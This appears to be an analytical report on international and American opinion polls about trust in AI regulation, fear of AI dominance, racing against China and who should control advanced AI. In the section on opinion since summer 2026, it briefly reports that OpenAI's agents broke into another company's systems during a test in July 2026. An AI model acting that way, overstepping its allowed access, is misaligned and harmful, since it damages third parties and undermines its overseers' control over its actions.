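In Pew's 25-country survey of early 2025, a median of 55 per cent had at least some trust in their own country to regulate AI effectively, and a median of 32 per cent did not (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi 2025, *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*). Trust was highest in India, where 89 per cent had at least some and 71 per cent had a lot. It was lowest in Greece, at 22 per cent.

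Americans split almost evenly on whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives Pew's figures as 44 per cent trusting it and 47 per cent distrusting it. Only 13 per cent trusted China to regulate AI. Even if everyone who trusted China distrusted the United States, at least 34 per cent of Americans (47 − 13) distrusted their own country and did not trust China either, and the share could be as high as 47 per cent. These people had an obvious reason to fear AI dominance by either country.

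Much of this distrust depends on who is in office. In most of the countries, supporters of the governing party were more likely than other people to trust their country to regulate AI, although Poushter and colleagues note that in a few, non-supporters were less likely to answer. The United States fits this pattern, since Democrats had become the more doubtful party by February 2026. An election could therefore end Democrats' two-sided fear, unless they conclude that no administration should have such power because the other party will sometimes win.

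The polling company Ipsos found lower trust than Pew. In its survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted between 21 March and 4 April 2025, an average of 54 per cent trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. The United States came last, at 31 per cent, just below Japan and Hungary. Singapore came first, at 81 per cent, followed by Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand, which are also in South-East Asia.

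| Country | Trust own country to regulate AI effectively (Pew) | Trust own government to regulate AI responsibly (Ipsos) |
|---|---|---|
| India | 89% | 65% |
| Indonesia | about two-thirds or more | 76% |
| South Africa | about two-thirds or more | 55% |
| Germany | about two-thirds or more | 49% |
| Netherlands | about two-thirds or more | 48% |
| Australia | about two-thirds or more | 46% |
| United States | 44% | 31% |
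| Greece | 22% | not surveyed |

Pew and Ipsos interviewed people at nearly the same time, so changing opinion can't explain gaps of this size. Wording may explain part of them. Pew asked about the respondent's country and Ipsos about the government, and a Dutch voter who dislikes the current cabinet may still trust the country's courts and regulators. "Responsibly" may also be a harder standard than "effectively", since a government could enforce a bad rule effectively. Differences in how the two organisations recruited respondents could account for the rest. Americans are among the least trusting publics in both surveys.

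Neither survey provides a Chinese figure to compare with the American one. Stanford HAI gives Chinese results for some of Ipsos's questions, but not for trust in government. Direct questions also tend to overstate trust in government in China.

The Australian data show that people can distrust both the United States and China without distrusting governments in general. About two-thirds of Australians told Pew they trusted their own country to regulate AI, and 67 per cent distrusted the United States to do so, so at least a third trusted Australia while distrusting the United States. These people object to a foreign power and could look to their own government for protection.

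### Distrust of a regulator and fear of domination

People may distrust a government to regulate AI because they think it is incompetent, or because they think it would use AI against them. Only the second reason is close to a fear of domination. A retired engineer in Athens may believe that Greek officials could never write a workable rule for chatbots, yet have no fear that Greece would dominate anyone with AI. Pew's question groups her with a Greek dissident who expects the police to use AI to watch him.

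Much of the American distrust seems to be about government inaction. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 adult citizens between 16 June and 19 July, in which 68 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In a 2025 survey across all 50 states, 41 per cent of Americans expected federal regulation not to go far enough, 27 per cent expected it to go too far, and about a third were not sure, according to Stanford HAI. Stricter regulation would require the government to use more of its power over AI, so people who fear that power would be unlikely to ask for it unless they wanted the rules to bind the police and the armed forces too.

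The OECD, a club of mostly wealthy democracies, came closer to separating competence from intentions. In its 2025 survey on trust in public institutions, people rated from 0 to 10 how confident they were that government agencies would achieve six outcomes when using AI. The subject was therefore the government's own use of AI, not its regulation of other people's. OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) counts scores of 6 or more as confidence, and averages the national results:

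| Outcome | Confident |
|---|---|
| Services better tailored to people's needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Human oversight of critical decisions | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Openness about how government uses AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

People were more confident that AI would make government work better than that officials would use it fairly and openly. The gap between the top and bottom rows is a modest 11 points, and the lower rows don't measure only trust in officials' intentions. A person may doubt that an agency will protect personal information because they expect officials to misuse it or because they expect criminals to steal it.

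About 35 per cent were not confident of any of the six outcomes. This group includes anyone who gave every outcome a score of 5 or answered "don't know" throughout. Neutral and "don't know" answers together made up as much as a quarter of the responses to some questions, so fewer than 35 per cent were firmly distrustful.

People who trusted their government tended to be more optimistic about its use of AI, but countries with high overall trust were not always more optimistic. In Norway, for example, more than 40 per cent of people had low confidence in how their government would use AI.

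High trust doesn't rule out a two-sided fear either. Someone who trusts a government to regulate AI trusts it to do a limited job under laws that courts and voters can enforce. AI dominance would remove some of those limits, at least abroad. An Indian who trusts India's regulators a lot might still think that no country, not even India, should be able to impose its terms on other countries. The 89 per cent in India therefore lack one reason for a two-sided fear, but pollsters have not asked them about the others.

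### Companies and the AI they make

AI companies could also dominate, since a firm may take the lead in AI before a state does. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports that 48 per cent trusted companies that use AI to keep their data safe, while 54 per cent trusted their government to regulate AI. Data protection is a narrower matter than regulation, so the 6-point gap doesn't show that people would rather have governments than companies in control.

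People trusted AI chatbots more than the companies that make them in an international survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that studies public involvement in decisions about AI. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, which covers seven rounds of questions put to more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, reports that 55 per cent trusted AI chatbots and about 34 per cent trusted AI companies.

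The two questions set different standards. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, people rated how far they trusted chatbots "to act in their best interests" and companies "to do what is right". A person could believe that a chatbot gives them useful advice and that its maker treats workers or artists badly. Some of the 21-point gap may therefore come from the wording, though the gap appeared in three separate rounds.

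The project claims that 58 per cent of people trust chatbots more than their elected representatives. The statement they agreed with was that AI could make better decisions on people's behalf than their government representatives. Some may have agreed out of contempt for politicians rather than a wish to be governed by software. Those who meant it literally may worry less about AI holding power than about particular people holding it.

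The samples are too small to describe individual countries. Each round had about 1,000 participants, and Collective Intelligence Project staff describe one round as a stratified sample from around 70 countries. That is about 14 people per country, which would give a national result a margin of error of 26 points even if the selection were random. Pooling all seven rounds would give nearly 90 people per country and a margin of about 10 points, provided that different people took part each time. Participants also answered through an online system that uses AI, so people who dislike or never use AI are probably underrepresented. The combined percentages can support the broad finding that people separate tools from their makers, but not conclusions about whether Americans or Chinese people trust their own country's AI companies.

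### Big Tech and big government in the United States

American voters now fear large technology companies at least as much as they fear their government. In a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters on 12–15 June 2026, 52 per cent named "Big Tech" as the greater threat to the country's future and 47 per cent named big government, compared with 35 and 58 per cent in 2019 (Fox News, *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*).

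Big Tech's 5-point lead could be due to chance, since the margin of error on the gap between the two answers is about 6 points with 1,002 respondents. The change since 2019 is much more certain. The gap moved 28 points, reversing the order of the two answers, which is more than three times the margin of about 8.5 points for a change between two polls of this size.

Trump was president during both polls, so a change of party in the White House can't explain the reversal. Chris Anderson, a Democratic pollster who helps run the survey, suggests that voters wonder whether rapid growth has given too much power to companies that the public cannot hold to account. This is plausible, but the reported results don't include voters' reasons. "Big Tech" also covers social media and online shopping, so a parent worried about teenagers' phone use could choose it without thinking of AI.

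Republicans and independents were about equally divided, while very conservative voters named big government by an 11-point margin. Voters had to choose the power they feared more, so the 47 per cent who chose big government may also think Big Tech is a serious threat, and vice versa. Nearly all voters were willing to name a threat inside their own country, but they could do so while thinking that neither threat was grave. Some 79 per cent were also confident that they controlled technology rather than being controlled by it, much the same as nearly 30 years ago.

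### Authoritarian control and concentration of power

One American study asked about two worries close to fear of domination by one's own side: authoritarian control and concentration of power. In October 2025 Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning and decision-making, asked 403 Americans to rate their concern about 16 possible harms from AI from 0 ("Not at all concerned") to 4 ("Extremely concerned"). In *What concerns people about AI?*, Travis M. ranks the harms by average score. Misinformation came first, scams and manipulation second, "AI used for authoritarian control" third, job losses fourth and "concentration of power caused by AI" fifth. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in every domain, came thirteenth.

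The 95 per cent confidence intervals of the top three worries did not overlap with those of any worry from fifth place down, so authoritarian control scored clearly higher than concentration of power. The order below third place is much less certain, since many neighbouring intervals overlap. People who worried about one harm also tended to worry about the others, with an average correlation of 0.48 between any two, so the ranking describes fairly small differences on top of a general unease about AI.

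Both definitions were broad enough that an American could have been thinking of the Chinese government, the US government or a company in California. Participants read that authoritarian control meant "regimes or powerful entities" using AI for mass surveillance, manipulation and the suppression of freedoms. Concentration of power meant that a few "individuals, corporations, or governments" could gain disproportionate control over society by monopolising advanced AI.

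About half the participants also read a longer description of each worry. The description of authoritarian control mentioned an arrest in China after facial recognition picked out one person in a stadium crowd. The description of concentration of power was about companies whose AI does much of society's work. The first may have drawn attention to a foreign government and the second to domestic companies. Across all 16 worries, the longer descriptions raised the average score by only 0.14 points, which could be due to chance, but this average doesn't show whether the examples changed whom people pictured as responsible.

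Of the two, concentration of power is closer to the general idea of AI dominance, because its definition covers any holder, domestic or foreign. It may rank lower because people find abuses like surveillance easier to picture than the power that makes them possible, such as a monopoly on advanced AI.

Neither worry was noticeably linked to political views. Conservatives were less concerned than progressives about only two of the 16 harms, inequality and bias, and the differences were small. Trust in government to regulate AI, by contrast, depends heavily on party. One possible explanation is that both groups fear authoritarian control but picture different people exercising it.

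The study is also small, and its participants came from Clearer Thinking's own recruitment platform. Three-quarters of them claimed at least moderate knowledge of AI, so they may differ from the wider public.

### Questions about abuse at home

American pollsters asked more directly about domestic abuse of AI in early 2026, during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company a deadline to allow the armed forces broader use of its models or lose a $200 million contract. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) explains that Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. By early March, the Pentagon had formally designated the company a supply-chain risk.

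ITIF (2026), a Washington technology policy think tank, polled 1,976 American adults online on 25 February. Some 70 per cent agreed that using AI to monitor Americans without a court-issued warrant violates the US Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches; 67 per cent also agreed that technology companies have a responsibility to set limits on the use of their products even if the government disagrees.

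The 70 per cent made a legal judgement, and they may not expect the government to break the law or regard such monitoring as a catastrophe. They were also agreeing with a statement, and some people tend to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a smaller majority on a question that offered two sides, with 53 per cent willing to let AI companies bar uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons and 29 per cent saying the companies must give the armed forces full access.

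Other polls taken around the same time found similar majorities. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Three quarters of Americans support limits on AI surveillance, autonomous weapons* (2026) reports a Morning Consult poll of 2,200 adults between 6 and 8 March. The sponsor campaigns for AI rules. The question combined surveillance with weapons, so people who objected to only one may have answered the same way as people who objected to both.

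Demand Progress, another advocacy group, published a poll that asked about personal data and military operations separately. It found that 66 per cent of voters, including 52 per cent of Republicans, thought the government should not be able to force AI companies to give it unrestricted access for analysing citizens' personal data. For military operations, 53 per cent opposed such a power. The difference suggests that some Americans would trust their government to use AI against foreign enemies but not to analyse their own data. Most Republicans objected to the use of personal data even though a Republican was president, which suggests that the objection is not only partisan.

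Still, people can oppose surveillance at home without opposing American dominance abroad. A voter in Texas might insist that the FBI get a warrant before it uses AI to read his messages, and also want the United States to have enough of a lead in AI to dictate terms to China. His fear of his government's power is one-sided, because it covers only its power over Americans. Another voter might fear American dominance as well, thinking that a government strong enough to impose terms on the whole world could not be held to its own constitution. Both voters would be in the same majority in the polls on the Anthropic dispute.

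## Support for racing and how question wording changes it

Many Americans who distrust their own government with AI still want their country to stay ahead of China, but how far they would go depends on what they would have to give up. Racing means developing AI as fast as possible to stay ahead of a rival, with some loss of safeguards, so a pollster who asks about it has to describe both the rival and that loss. These descriptions strongly affect the answers. In one American poll, a reminder about China cut the margin favoring caution over speed from 47 points to 17.

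### The arms-race experiment of 2019

In January 2019, almost four years before ChatGPT, GovAI published an experiment on how Americans respond to arguments about an AI arms race. It formed part of the survey that also asked about 15 global risks. Zhang and Dafoe, in *Artificial Intelligence*, told all 2,000 respondents that leading analysts believed the United States and China were starting an AI arms race, investing billions of dollars in surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations and propaganda. They then divided the respondents at random into four groups:

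- The control group read nothing more.
- The nationalism group read that some military and industry leaders wanted the government to invest much more to stay ahead of China. A quotation from a leaked official memo warned that China was on a path to "getting there first".
- The war-risk group read that both countries might rush to deploy military AI they could not control, with a risk of rapid escalation to nuclear weapons. Elon Musk's warning that competition over AI was the likeliest cause of a third world war followed.
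- The common-humanity group read the same passage about loss of control, but with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking. He warned that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, and added that researchers could also create AI "for the good of the world".

Everyone then rated two statements, in random order. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if this might worsen the arms race. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if it had to give up some of its advantages. GovAI published the full answers, which combine as follows:

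| Group | Invest more: agree | Invest more: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Nationalism | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| War risk | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

The texts barely changed opinion. Only the war-risk text had a detectable effect, and GovAI reports that it reduced agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. The share who agreed fell by only 3 points, well within the margin of about 6 points for a difference between groups of this size. The share who disagreed rose by 6 points, which is less likely to be due to chance. The 27 per cent probably refers to the average score on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Excluding people who answered "I don't know", the average was about 0.62 in the control group and 0.43 in the war-risk group, a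 fall of roughly 30 per cent from a low starting point.

Even this effect is doubtful. The researchers compared three texts with the control group on two statements, making six comparisons. If none of the texts had any effect, there would be about a 26 per cent chance of at least one comparison being significant at the 5 per cent level (1 − 0.95⁶, treating the comparisons as independent). The common-humanity group also read about loss of control and nuclear escalation, but its support for military investment did not fall. Musk's mention of a world war may have made the difference, or the result may have been a fluke.

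The failure of the nationalist text is easier to explain. Every group, including the control group, had just read that an arms race was under way, and the statement about investment mentioned falling behind China. The experiment therefore measured the effect of further arguments on people who already had a race in mind, not the effect of telling them about the race.

About half of respondents agreed with each statement, and a person's view of military investment barely predicted their view of cooperation (the correlation was −0.05). Many people saw no contradiction in doing both. GovAI reports a correlation of −0.12 in the war-risk group, which the researchers took as a sign that these respondents were more inclined to see the policies as alternatives. The control group's correlation was −0.06, and with about 490 people in the war-risk group, a difference that small could also be due to chance.

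### Forced choices between speed and safeguards

People can agree with both statements without showing which they would give up, so American pollsters have since used forced-choice questions. In the best known, from a 2025 survey by Gallup and SCSP, 80 per cent of respondents wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Only 9 per cent wanted it to develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant reducing those rules, and 11 per cent were unsure. Republicans and independents chose the rules almost as often (79 per cent) as Democrats did (88 per cent).

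In the same survey, 79 per cent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59 per cent (80 + 79 − 100) must have wanted both the rules and the lead. These people wanted the United States to lead but not to race, at least when the only drawback of rules was a slower pace.

Gallup's wording favours the rules in two ways. "Maintain" implies that they are already in place, and people tend to prefer keeping what they have. The question also omits how much slower development would be and who might overtake the United States as a result. Someone who imagines a delay of a few months could choose the rules but change their mind if the delay put China ahead for a decade.

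Change Research mentioned that drawback in its April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters, and a majority still preferred stricter rules. Republicans were less keen than other voters, but more of them wanted regulation than opposed it. A year earlier, the firm found majorities for stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive, and for slowing China's AI development. Its article gives no percentages for these choices, so it isn't clear whether mentioning China reduced the majority.

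The AI Policy Institute, which advocates a more cautious approach to AI, polled 1,040 Americans in June 2024. According to TIME, 75 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The pollsters described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. People could therefore choose caution because they feared China, so the result doesn't show that they put safety above rivalry.

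The same poll also asked voters to choose between two uses of an American advantage. Half thought the United States should use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and aggressive testing, while 23 per cent preferred building such a system as fast as possible to gain a decisive advantage over China. The more popular option rejects racing, but it still relies on the United States being strong enough to impose restrictions on everyone else, which is a form of AI dominance. It might appeal to people with a two-sided fear because it would stop every country, and to people with a one-sided fear because Americans would do the enforcing.

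### Naming the rival

America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, came closest to measuring how much mentioning China changes people's answers. It asked the same question twice in one poll, which is undated but refers to a 2022 White House document. At first, 66 per cent of respondents preferred policies that limit rapid AI development in the United States, and 19 per cent preferred policies that allow it. After considering the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 50 per cent preferred limits and 33 per cent preferred allowing rapid development.

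The shift is large, but it probably overstates the effect of simply naming China. Respondents had just considered one side of the argument, and some would have guessed why they were being asked again. There was no control group to show how many would have changed their answers anyway. Asking each half of a randomly split sample a different version would have been a better test. The 2019 experiment did use random groups, and its nationalist text had no detectable effect, although everyone in it had already heard about China.

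The project also found that 43 per cent, the largest group but not a majority, considered the Chinese Communist Party becoming the world leader in AI a greater risk to American safety than rapid AI development in the United States. Only 23 per cent of the youngest voters gave this answer, which fits Pew's later finding that young adults care least about an American lead. The question is a poor measure of whether people would accept a race, because a person can think a Chinese lead is the greater risk and still want limits at home. Some respondents must have held both views, since only 33 per cent favoured rapid development even after the reminder.

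| Poll | Option for caution | Option for speed | Caution | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup and SCSP, 2025 | Keep rules, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% | 9% |
| America's New Majority Project, first time | Limit rapid development | Allow rapid development | 66% | 19% |
| America's New Majority Project, after the reminder about China | Limit development | Develop as quickly as possible | 50% | 33% |
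| AI Policy Institute, 2024 | Use the American advantage to stop any country building powerful AI | Outpace China and gain a decisive advantage | 50% | 23% |

Caution was the most popular choice in every row, but only half of respondents chose it in the two rows that mention China. The comparison is rough because the polls differ in date, sample and wording, and only the two rows from America's New Majority Project come from the same people. In Politico's September 2026 poll, Americans were split on whether to accept falling behind to reduce the risk from AI, which suggests that a concrete risk of losing the lead can erase caution's advantage.

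Vague wording can make it unclear whether people fear a rival country's lead or the competition itself. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans what effect AI would have over the next ten years on "U.S. competition with China". Its *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) shows that 43 per cent answered negative, 5 per cent positive and 30 per cent not sure. People could answer "negative" because they expected China to pull ahead, in which case they might want to race, or because they expected the rivalry to become more dangerous, in which case they might want to stop.

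### What the sponsors wanted to know

Sponsors can usually get a useful number without falsifying anything, by choosing which considerations respondents hear. TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, surveyed 1,978 registered voters in November 2025. Its *National Tracking Poll* (2025) reports that 69 per cent would be concerned if "adversaries like China" won the AI race. Calling China an adversary invites concern, and the question mentioned no drawbacks of racing. The figure is close to RAND's 72 per cent, but neither measures what people would give up to win.

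The AI Policy Institute had the opposite interest. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports the institute's June 2026 poll, which put a series of forced choices to 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels. Mandatory safety standards were preferred by 78 per cent and no regulation by 8 per cent. Few people will defend having no rules for a powerful technology, and a government that wanted to race would be unlikely to describe its policy that way. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 per cent across eight questions, depending on the framing.

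In the same survey, support for a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's depended heavily on the alternative offered. It was 63 per cent when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21 per cent when the alternative was mandatory standards. Campaigners for and against a ban could each accurately quote the figure that suits them. Similarly, a poll that offered only a race or a halt might find a majority for a halt that would disappear if slower, regulated development were also an option.

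Polls from different sponsors can even seem to contradict each other on who should write the rules. TechNet reports that 75 per cent want a single national AI policy, while the AI Policy Institute reports that only 16 per cent would bar states from regulating AI. Many people presumably like the idea of one national standard but want their state to act until Congress agrees on one, the option half of the institute's respondents chose.

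A poll result is more credible when it runs against what its sponsor would like to show. SCSP promotes American competitiveness and still found 80 per cent support for keeping the rules. America's New Majority Project said its data showed that the Chinese threat could "soften support for restrictions", but it still found limits ahead by 17 points. The AI Policy Institute's results point the same way, but they would be weaker evidence on their own because they fit what their sponsor would like to show.

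### Support that depends on what others do

Some people oppose an AI capability in general but would want their country to have it if a rival did. In the 2025 Gallup survey, 39 per cent of Americans supported developing AI-enabled weapons for use in military conflicts and 48 per cent opposed it, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*. When respondents were asked to suppose that another country was working on such weapons, support rose to 53 per cent, and strong support rose by 13 points to 25 per cent. The headline names China, but the reported question referred to other countries in general, so some respondents may have been thinking of Russia.

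If nobody who supported the weapons at first changed their mind, 39 per cent supported them regardless, 14 per cent supported them only if others were building them, and 47 per cent did not support them either way. Support reached a majority, 53 per cent, only when others were building the weapons.

If two countries, A and B, both have publics that divide in this way and governments that follow the majority, a rumour can start a race between them. As long as people in each country believe the other is not building AI weapons, only 39 per cent support building them and neither government does. If a rumour then spreads in A that B has started, support in A rises to 53 per cent and A begins to build. People in B see this, support there also rises to 53 per cent, and B builds too. Support won't fall back even if the rumour proves false, because by then both countries are building.

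The reasoning of someone in the middle group can be set out with numbers. Suppose she lives in A and scores the possible outcomes as follows:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **A races** | 7 | 4 |

A citizen of country A most wants both countries to hold back, even more than she wants A to win. If she thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, she expects a score of 10*p* if A holds back and 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 3*p*, if A races. Holding back is therefore better only if *p* exceeds 4/7, or about 57 per cent. If she thinks there is an even chance that B will hold back, she will support racing, even though she would prefer that neither country race.

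Americans have tended to doubt that China would cooperate. On average, respondents to the 2019 survey put the likelihood of cooperation between the two countries at 48 per cent for making AI safe and aligned with human values, and at 40 per cent for preventing surveillance that violates civil liberties. In the poll by America's New Majority Project, 74 per cent did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI. Neither question measures *p* exactly, but many people who prefer mutual restraint would back a race if they held beliefs like these. Inspections that made cheating easy to detect could reduce their support for racing, even if their preferences stayed the same.

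Inspections would not persuade someone who wants to win above all. Suppose her neighbour gives 10 to A racing alone and 7 to mutual restraint, and agrees with her about the other two outcomes. Racing is worth 10*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 6*p*, to him and holding back is worth 7*p*. Racing is worth more at every value of *p*, so he would race even if he were certain that B would not. Both neighbours would tell a pollster that A should race. Only a question about what they would want if B held back would distinguish them, and the trade-off polls above do not include that question.

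### Racing outside the United States

Survey questions that force a choice between speed and safeguards, as the American ones do, are hard to find in Europe, India and China. The seven-country conjoint experiment on control of advanced AI does touch on the choice between safety and innovation, though. Part of the reason for the gap may be that the American question doesn't apply well elsewhere. Germans, for example, can't choose to stay ahead of China in AI because Germany is not ahead. The nearest equivalent would be to ask whether to loosen European rules to catch up, or whether to depend less on American suppliers.

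*Beyond Killer Robots*, a study of military AI, allows a partial test of whether fear of other states drives support in other countries. In January 2026, Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people online in each of nine places: China, Taiwan, the United States, Britain, Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system was the least popular use in all nine places, but its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain (3.89).

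The researchers expected people who distrusted the major powers (China, Russia and the United States) to be more supportive of military AI, because they would see it as a necessary defence. They compared people who were alike in age, sex, education and their other answers.

| One point higher on a 7-point scale of | Change in support for military AI |
|---|---|
| Seeing AI as beneficial to society | +0.45 |
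| Readiness to use military force | +0.17 |
| Seeing AI as risky for society | +0.10 |
| Trust in the major powers | −0.02 |

Trust in the major powers made hardly any difference to support. People with the most trust would be only about 0.12 points less supportive than those with the least, compared with a gap of 2.7 points between people with the highest and lowest opinions of AI's benefits. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia more were slightly more supportive, by at most 0.05 per point of distrust. Distrust of China made no clear difference anywhere, including in the United States and Taiwan.

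This does not necessarily contradict the Gallup result, in which the thought of another country's weapons raised support by 14 points, because the two surveys measured different things. People can distrust China without having been told that it is building a particular weapon, and they can find a military use appropriate without wanting to build the weapon faster than a rival. The comparison may also hide part of the effect of threat. If fear of China makes people more willing to use force, holding that willingness constant removes this part of the fear's effect.

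One finding does fit the logic of conditional support. People who thought AI was riskier were slightly more supportive of military AI, though the researchers had expected the opposite. The researchers suggest that some respondents fear AI because it is powerful, expect other states to build it for war, and conclude that their own state must have it too. They also suggest that people who rate AI as risky may simply think it matters more. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations.

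General attitudes to technology and force therefore seem to explain more of the support than fear of a named rival does. Only about 5 per cent of the variation in support was between the nine publics, and the rest was within them. Support was higher in China and Taiwan than in the European countries, but the study has no question on whether respondents wanted a race.

### Opinion since the summer of 2026

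In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, and by September leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown. President Trump resisted, arguing that China would gain an advantage. If these events changed how Americans feel about the pace of AI, polls from late September should show it.

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 per cent of 2,140 adults surveyed between 24 and 28 September thought so, while 8 per cent thought development was too slow. Before the incidents, between 29 May and 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 65 per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly and 1 per cent too slowly. The "too fast" totals are almost identical, but about 12 per cent of YouGov's respondents gave none of the three answers about pace, compared with about 1 per cent of AP-NORC's. Among those who did give one, about 74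 per cent in YouGov's poll and 65 per cent in AP-NORC's said "too fast", so the share holding that view could have fallen between the polls.

They could also conceal only differences between pollsters. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) gives 71 per cent for a YouGov poll in May, 6 points above the figure a few weeks later. Because results in the same series can shift that much, comparing polls from two organisations can rule out a dramatic change in opinion but not a modest one.

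The gap between the parties looked different in September. In the YouGov poll, 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll, the figures were 76 and 54 per cent. Trump's opposition to a slowdown may have persuaded some Republicans that the pace was acceptable, especially as he tied the issue to China. Differences in the samples or in how the polls treated party-leaning independents could explain some of the change, but probably not the whole 12-point drop among Republicans.

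Comparisons by age need more caution because polls disagree. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that people under 30 were more worried about the pace than people aged 60 or over. The Annenberg survey, another probability sample, also found more pessimism among the young. YouGov and the AI Policy Institute, which survey online volunteers, found older people more concerned. The difference could arise because young people who volunteer for online surveys are keener on technology than other young people. If so, these surveys would also overstate the public's support for racing.

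The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed the same panel twice, in February and March and then in June and July 2026, which removes differences between samples. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65 per cent to 68 per cent, which could be chance. Nearly all of the second round took place before the July break-in became public, so it serves as a baseline and can't show the incident's effect. Individual opinions were less settled than the totals suggest. The correlation between a person's two answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64, which means many people changed their answers, in both directions, within a few months. Question wording can sway opinions this unsettled. Asking the same panel again would be the most reliable way to find out whether the events of the summer and autumn had any lasting effect.

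In the September CBS News poll, most people thought the United States had to outpace China, but most also wanted AI development to slow down, though very few wanted it stopped completely. The forced choices miss this combination of views. The two goals conflict unless the American lead is large or China slows down as well, and many respondents may not have thought about which of these they were assuming. For those who assumed China would slow down, the obvious policy would be an agreement with Beijing rather than a race, but their answers would count as support for both.

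## Whether any single country should control advanced AI

Americans who prefer safeguards to speed could still expect the United States to control advanced AI once someone has built it. Researchers have come closer to the question of control by asking whom people would trust to run the most capable systems, whether countries should regulate AI separately or together, and whether any single country should have sole control. Only the last question measures opinion on dominance in the strict sense, and it has the least evidence.

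### Whom Americans would trust to manage advanced AI

RAND's 2025 survey, which found wide concern about a Chinese lead, also asked its 2,000 respondents to rate out of 10 the importance of having a responsible body monitor AI that rivals or exceeds human abilities. Seventy-eight per cent gave it 6 or more, and 48 per cent gave it 10. RAND then asked, "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" It offered seven answers in random order: the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" and "none of the above".

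Sargent and colleagues report that "none of the above" was the most common answer. More than half of the other respondents chose one of the two partnerships, while the US government and private firms had moderate support. Because each partnership drew fewer people than "none of the above", more than 20 per cent of respondents must have chosen that answer. If the share was 30 per cent, the two partnerships together could have had the support of little more than 35 per cent of all respondents.

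Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as a way of declining to answer, but people might also choose it because they trust nobody with such systems and so fear dominance by anyone. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults, gives some support to both readings. One in five respondents trusted no one for guidance on AI safety. That answer was most common among people who had never used AI (35 per cent) or said they knew nothing about it (31 per cent), who may not have had a view, but it was almost as common among people who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact (30 per cent), who presumably did.

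As early as 2019, GovAI reported that Americans trusted technology companies and non-governmental organisations more than the government to manage AI. But they trusted universities and the US military most to build it. People who feared American dominance in AI would be unlikely to place so much trust in the military.

### How concern about China affects the choice

Sargent and colleagues also used a multinomial logit model to estimate how respondents' traits were related to their answers. For each trait, the model estimates the change in the odds of choosing each option rather than "none of the above", holding the other traits constant. Each extra point of concern about a Chinese lead, on a scale from 0 to 10, multiplied the odds of choosing the US government by 1.14 and those of choosing private firms by 1.11. It multiplied the odds of choosing the multinational partnership by 0.96, a small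 decrease that could be due to chance.

The effect is easier to judge in percentages. Take a man born between 1965 and 1979, with a household income between $50,000 and $99,999, who gives 10 out of 10 to the importance of monitoring and to the importance of American leadership. The published coefficients imply these chances for each answer:

| Answer | No concern about a Chinese lead (0) | Greatest concern (10) |
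|---|---|---|
| Multinational partnership | 56% | 31% |
| Public-private partnership | 26% | 35% |
| US government | 5% | 16% |
| Private firms | 4% | 10% |
| None of the above | 9% | 8% |

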